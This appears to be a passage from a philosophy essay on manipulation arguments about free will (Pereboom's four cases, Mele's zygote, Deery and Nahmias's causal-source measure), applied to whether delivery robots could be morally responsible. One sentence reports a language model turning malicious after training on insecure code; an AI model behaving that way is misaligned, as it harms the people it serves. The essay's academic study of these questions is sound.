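Michael McKenna agrees that the four cases don't differ in any relevant way, but he resists the conclusion by working through them in the opposite order. His paper, *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008), gave this response its name. Someone undecided about determinism has no reason to assume that Plum escapes blame in Case 4, where he had an ordinary childhood. If the cases are alike, she has no reason to assume it in Case 1 either. McKenna also thinks Plum looks less like a puppet when we imagine him more fully, as a man who has cared about people, given in to selfishness and sometimes regretted it.

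Pereboom replies that an undecided person should be willing to learn from Case 1. In everyday life we don't see most of the causes of a decision, and the button makes one of them obvious. This is a fair use of a thought experiment, but the button also draws attention away from Plum's own reasoning, without which the killing would not have happened.

The hard line is most difficult to accept in Case 1. If a stranger pressed a button and the courier then decided to ride straight at a child, the courier's friends would surely want to blame the stranger. Fischer therefore treats the cases differently. He holds that the process behind Plum's decision is Plum's own in Case 2, because the neuroscientists finished their work at the start of his life, but not in Case 1. Pereboom disagrees in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, arguing that Plum owns his reasoning about as much in one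 case as in the other. He seems to be right, as long as the button only strengthens a way of reasoning that Plum often uses anyway.

Buckareff gives a more radical reason for separating the cases in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. He argues that when a manipulator intervenes directly, the process that leads to the killing is not an exercise of Plum's intentional agency at all. Plum would then fail a condition that every compatibilist accepts, and Pereboom could no longer use Case 1 as his starting point. But the argument does not apply to Plum in Case 2 or to Ernie, because nobody interferes with either man when he acts.

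### Does it matter what the designer wanted?

Fischer first imagines a more ordinary birth for Ernie. John and Mary use contraception, it fails, and Mary has Ernie. Thirty years later he does something wrong. A compatibilist who would otherwise hold him responsible will hardly change her mind on hearing about the contraception. It should not matter either if John and Mary had wanted a child, or one with particular traits. Fischer then supposes that they conceived Ernie at a certain moment because they believed that this would make him do that same wrong thing thirty years later. He thinks that even this would not affect whether Ernie is responsible, and that Diana's wishes do not affect it either.

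In another of Fischer's examples, a fertility clinic that is short of zygotes uses a random-number generator to choose whether Mary or another woman gets one. The generator picks Mary, a robot with no mind or aims implants the zygote in her, and the zygote develops into Ernie. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana, who has detailed plans for Ernie, and keeps everything else the same. He can't see how this change could make Ernie any less responsible.

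People who begin with Diana tend to excuse Ernie and then doubt everyone else's responsibility, whereas people who begin with John and Mary tend to blame Ernie and then stop worrying about Diana. Neither starting point is better justified than the other, so each weakens the case built on the other. Fischer calls this a dialectical stalemate. He doesn't claim to have proved that Ernie is responsible, and he thinks compatibilists need to support their view in some other way.

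The examples do show that a wish on its own changes nothing. But Diana, unlike John and Mary, could have picked a different zygote if she had wanted an honest son. In Fischer's clinic example, she implants the same zygote that the robot would have implanted, so her power to choose makes no difference to who Ernie is. Someone who thinks this power matters can accept everything Fischer says about intentions and still excuse Ernie in Mele's story.

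### Which cause best explains the theft?

A compatibilist who gives a soft-line reply excuses Ernie but not everyone else, and so has to find a relevant difference between them. It can't be the difference in history that separated Beth from Ann, because Diana replaced none of Ernie's values. Mele's complaint about compelled values doesn't apply either, because no compelled value moved Ernie to steal.

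Robyn Waller suggested in 2014 that the difference is Diana's effective intention: she intended the theft and successfully brought it about. Gudmunsen objects that people can manipulate others without intending what those others do. Suppose Diana foresees that carrying Ernie will change Mary's values and lead Mary to do something twenty years later, but Diana doesn't care whether Mary does it. Diana still seems to have manipulated Mary.

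In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a measure that doesn't depend only on the designer's intentions. They look for the causal source of an action, which is the cause with the most stable connection to it. They judge stability by whether changing the cause would change the action, and whether the cause would still have led to the action if the surrounding conditions had been different.

This might work as follows for the theft, using invented figures. There are 100 variations on Ernie's life, with different schools, weather or neighbours. If Diana wants the theft, she adjusts the zygote slightly to suit each variation, and the theft happens in all 100. Ernie's decision to steal leads to a theft in only 95, because in the other five the owner turns round in time. Diana's wish leads to the theft more reliably than Ernie's decision does, so her wish is the source of the theft. Danny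 is a thief whom nobody designed. His decision also leads to a theft in 95 variations. An event before his birth, such as his grandparents' first meeting, leads to it in perhaps three, since almost any change along the way would have given him a different life. Danny is therefore the source of his own theft, even though determinism is true in his universe as well.

This explains why a designer seems more threatening than a long chain of causes. Unlike the distant past, a designer adjusts her methods to get the result she wants. The measure also allows for shared responsibility when two causes are about equally stable.

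Hannah Tierney and David Glick pointed out in 2020 that the two ways of judging stability can conflict. One cause may be better at changing an action, while another leads to it under a wider range of conditions. Deery and Nahmias then need a rule for choosing between them. Tierney and Glick argue that any such rule will either assign responsibility in implausible ways or stop the measure from excusing people like Ernie. In one of their examples, a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might be the more stable cause of the crash, but the driver is obviously still to blame.

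Gudmunsen deals with the pothole by adding that only another agent's action can take responsibility away. Suppose that Beth walks through a freak electrical field that changes her values exactly as the brainwashers did. On Gudmunsen's view she is still autonomous, and he accepts this. It is difficult to see why, since she has lost everything she lost in the original story and the only difference is that no other agent caused the loss.

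Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, also question whether anyone like Diana could exist. They argue that in a world with laws like ours, determinism doesn't imply that perfect prediction is possible. This is a good reason not to judge real robots by Ernie, because no engineer has anything close to Diana's foresight. The argument helps less against Case 2, because Plum's neuroscientists need skill but not perfect foresight.

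### If nobody is responsible

If Pereboom is right, none of the robots, their engineers or the courier deserves blame. The company could still repair or withdraw a dangerous robot, just as a sceptic can support taking away a reckless driver's licence, but neither the robot nor the driver would deserve to suffer.

Scepticism about free will may apply even if determinism is false. Kristin Mickelson argues that Mele's argument is invalid as it stands. Even if neither Ernie nor anyone else in a deterministic universe is free, it doesn't follow that determinism is the reason. The reason might be that Ernie did not make himself the sort of person he is, which philosophers call constitutive luck. Chance events wouldn't change that, so if Mickelson's explanation is correct, people in an undetermined universe lack free will too, and so would a robot whose decisions depended on a quantum chip.

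### How people judge manipulated agents

Both arguments rely on the reader's first reaction that Ernie or Plum isn't responsible. Several researchers have tried to find out what produces this reaction.

In 2012 Chandra Sripada, whose theory of willpower divides the mind into two systems, compared people's judgements of a man who had been manipulated into wrongdoing with their judgements of a man who had not been manipulated. Participants rated how free the man was. They also rated possible reasons for thinking him unfree, such as whether he had false information, whether the act clashed with his deepest values, and whether he had ultimate control over it. Sripada then used statistical modelling to estimate which of these reasons explained the effect of manipulation on the freedom ratings.

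Suppose manipulation lowers the average freedom rating from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale (the figures are invented). If the gap shrinks to half a point among participants who agree on how well the act fitted the man's values, manipulation probably lowers the rating mainly by changing that judgement. If the gap stays near 3 points, something else explains the effect.

Sripada concluded that people excuse the manipulated man because they think the manipulation damaged his mind, not because he lacked ultimate control. This would help compatibilists, because Mele and Pereboom both stipulate that there was no such damage, and readers who excuse Plum may be ignoring that stipulation. But in 2016 Gunnar Björnsson used the same general method and got a different result. The effect in his data depended largely on the worry that factors outside the agent's control ultimately explained what he did,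 as Pereboom would expect, and most of it did not work through bad information or a clash with deep values.

In 2017, Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo published seven experiments on manipulated agents. The first confirmed that people hold such agents less responsible, and the other six varied the manipulation to find out which features mattered. Manipulation reduced judgments of responsibility most when it bypassed the agent's mental states, so that his thoughts and wishes made little difference to the outcome. Diana doesn't bypass Ernie's mind, because her plan works only if he deliberates and decides to steal. Much of the force of these stories may therefore come from readers picturing the agent as closer to a puppet.

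The manipulator's intentions also affect how much people blame the person manipulated. Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw found that people blame someone less if a third party arranged the situation to get him to do wrong, but only if he did exactly what the third party intended. They traced this to judgements about who caused the outcome. Their result fits Deery and Nahmias's account of causes better than Fischer's view that the designer's intentions are irrelevant. It doesn't refute Fischer, because he is arguing about whether Ernie is responsible, not about what most people would say. The participants in these studies were judging human beings, and might judge a robot more harshly or more kindly.

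### Four robots

Four delivery robots have each knocked over a cyclist. An operator was steering the first by remote control. The second was following a script, such as "forward 40 metres, turn left". A company trained the third to maximise an objective it had chosen, such as safe and punctual deliveries. The fourth came from open-ended artificial evolution, in which programs copy themselves with random changes and compete to survive, and nobody scores them against a target. An early system of this kind was Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Its programs competed for memory and processor time, and some evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves.

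The agents in the stories about Ernie and Plum have, by stipulation, every capacity that responsibility requires. No existing robot has been shown to have these capacities, so a "yes" in the table means only that a robot's origin wouldn't excuse it if it had them.

| Robot | Hard line (McKenna) | Historical view (Mele) | Causal source (Deery and Nahmias) | Intentions irrelevant (Fischer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
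| Steered remotely | No | No | No, the operator is the source | No |
| Scripted | No | No | No, the scriptwriter is the source | No |
| Trained on a chosen objective | Yes | Yes, unless the act rests on compelled values | Depends on the act | Yes |
| Evolved | Yes | Yes, unless the act rests on compelled values | Usually yes | Yes |

A sceptic would answer no in every row.

The remotely steered robot and the scripted one are blameless because neither weighs reasons. The scripted robot would be just as blameless if a lightning strike had written its script. The case is different if the operator alters the robot's reasoning by radio instead of steering its wheels. If the robot had a mind like Plum's, this would be Case 1, and McKenna would hold it responsible while Fischer would not.

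On the historical view, a new robot has no earlier values to lose, but a later software update could put the trained robot in Beth's position. If the robot had come to value patience with cyclists through its own reflection, and the company overwrote that value to speed up deliveries, the company would be doing to it what the dean did to Beth.

Deery and Nahmias's measure gives mixed results for the trained robot. If the company would keep retraining the robot until it braked for children on any street, the company is probably the source of that braking. But if the robot takes a short cut through a cycle lane that nobody at the company had thought about, and has a collision there, the robot is more likely to be the source of the collision. The company would then get credit for the robot's care, while the robot would get the blame for behaviour the company hadn't foreseen. A company that tested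 its robots less would also be the source of less of what they did. Courts could still hold it liable for negligence, since a careless maker can be at fault even when someone else is the source of the harm.

Gudmunsen is stricter about trained robots. He argues that designers are the source of most of what any present artificial system does, including systems that learn, because if they had wanted different behaviour, they would have built a different system. But this only addresses whether changing the designers' aims would change the behaviour. Developers can also get results they didn't aim for and couldn't predict, as with the language model that turned malicious after training on insecure code.

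Gudmunsen expects more from evolution. He thinks evolved drives protect people from having others take over their lives, because a manipulator has to overcome those drives as well as the victim's reasoning. An evolved robot might gain similar protection. But evolution only keeps other agents from being the source of the robot's actions, and the robot still needs the capacity to judge those actions. In practice, though, a company that wanted evolved robots to deliver meals would have to pick the ones that were good at it and breed from those. Gudmunsen counts dogs as designed because people bred them selectively, so he would have to say much the same about these robots.

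### Conditions on making a responsible robot

Gudmunsen (2025) argues in *Designing responsible agents* that engineered agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, contrary to Hakli and Mäkelä's claim in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that they can't be. The theories differ in how severely they restrict how people may design such an agent.

Engineers face the lightest restrictions under the hard-line view. They must produce an agent that recognises reasons, including moral ones, and acts on them, but they can use any method, including installing a complete adult character in an afternoon.

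A historical theory also restricts how the robot gets its values. The robot has to be able to act on values that it could give up or that it acquired through its own reflection, and nobody may overwrite those values without its consent. An update that improved its route-finding would be acceptable, but one that made it care less about cyclists would need its consent.

The theory of causal sources is the most restrictive, because it requires that the designers' choices not explain most of the robot's actions better than its own reasoning does. In earlier work defending a theory of this type, Gudmunsen considers several ways to meet this requirement. Engineers could choose a robot's desires at random from a list, but whoever wrote the list would still have too much influence. They could generate the desires themselves at random, but the result would probably not be a coherent agent. Or they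 could set out to make an autonomous robot. Gudmunsen rejects this too, because the engineers would still choose its brain, eyes and limbs, and so limit what it could do. This last objection is weak, because a robot's wheels explain why it never climbs stairs but not why it turned back to help a cyclist who had fallen.

Gudmunsen's conclusion answers Hakli and Mäkelä if at least one of these theories is true and engineers can meet its conditions. It is less secure as a claim about every theory, because scepticism about responsibility is also a well-known position, and no method of design would satisfy the sceptics. Accepting that Ernie is responsible also does not settle whether a robot with a goal it can never give up would be responsible, because Mele specifically ruled out that kind of motive for Ernie.

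It may also be impossible to meet the conditions set by the theory of causal sources on purpose. Suppose a company wants honest robots and would overcome any obstacle to get them. By Deery and Nahmias's measure, the company's determination explains a robot's honesty better than the robot's own judgement, so the robot gets no credit for telling the truth. The same would apply to a son whose mother would have moved house, changed schools or given up her career to raise him to be honest. Gudmunsen could reply that parents are the source of only some of what their children do, so the son is still responsible in general. But he would get no credit for his honesty, and few people would accept that about a man of forty who returns a wallet when nobody is looking. His mother's persistence seems to matter much less than whether he can now think about what she taught him and reject it if he finds good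 reason to.
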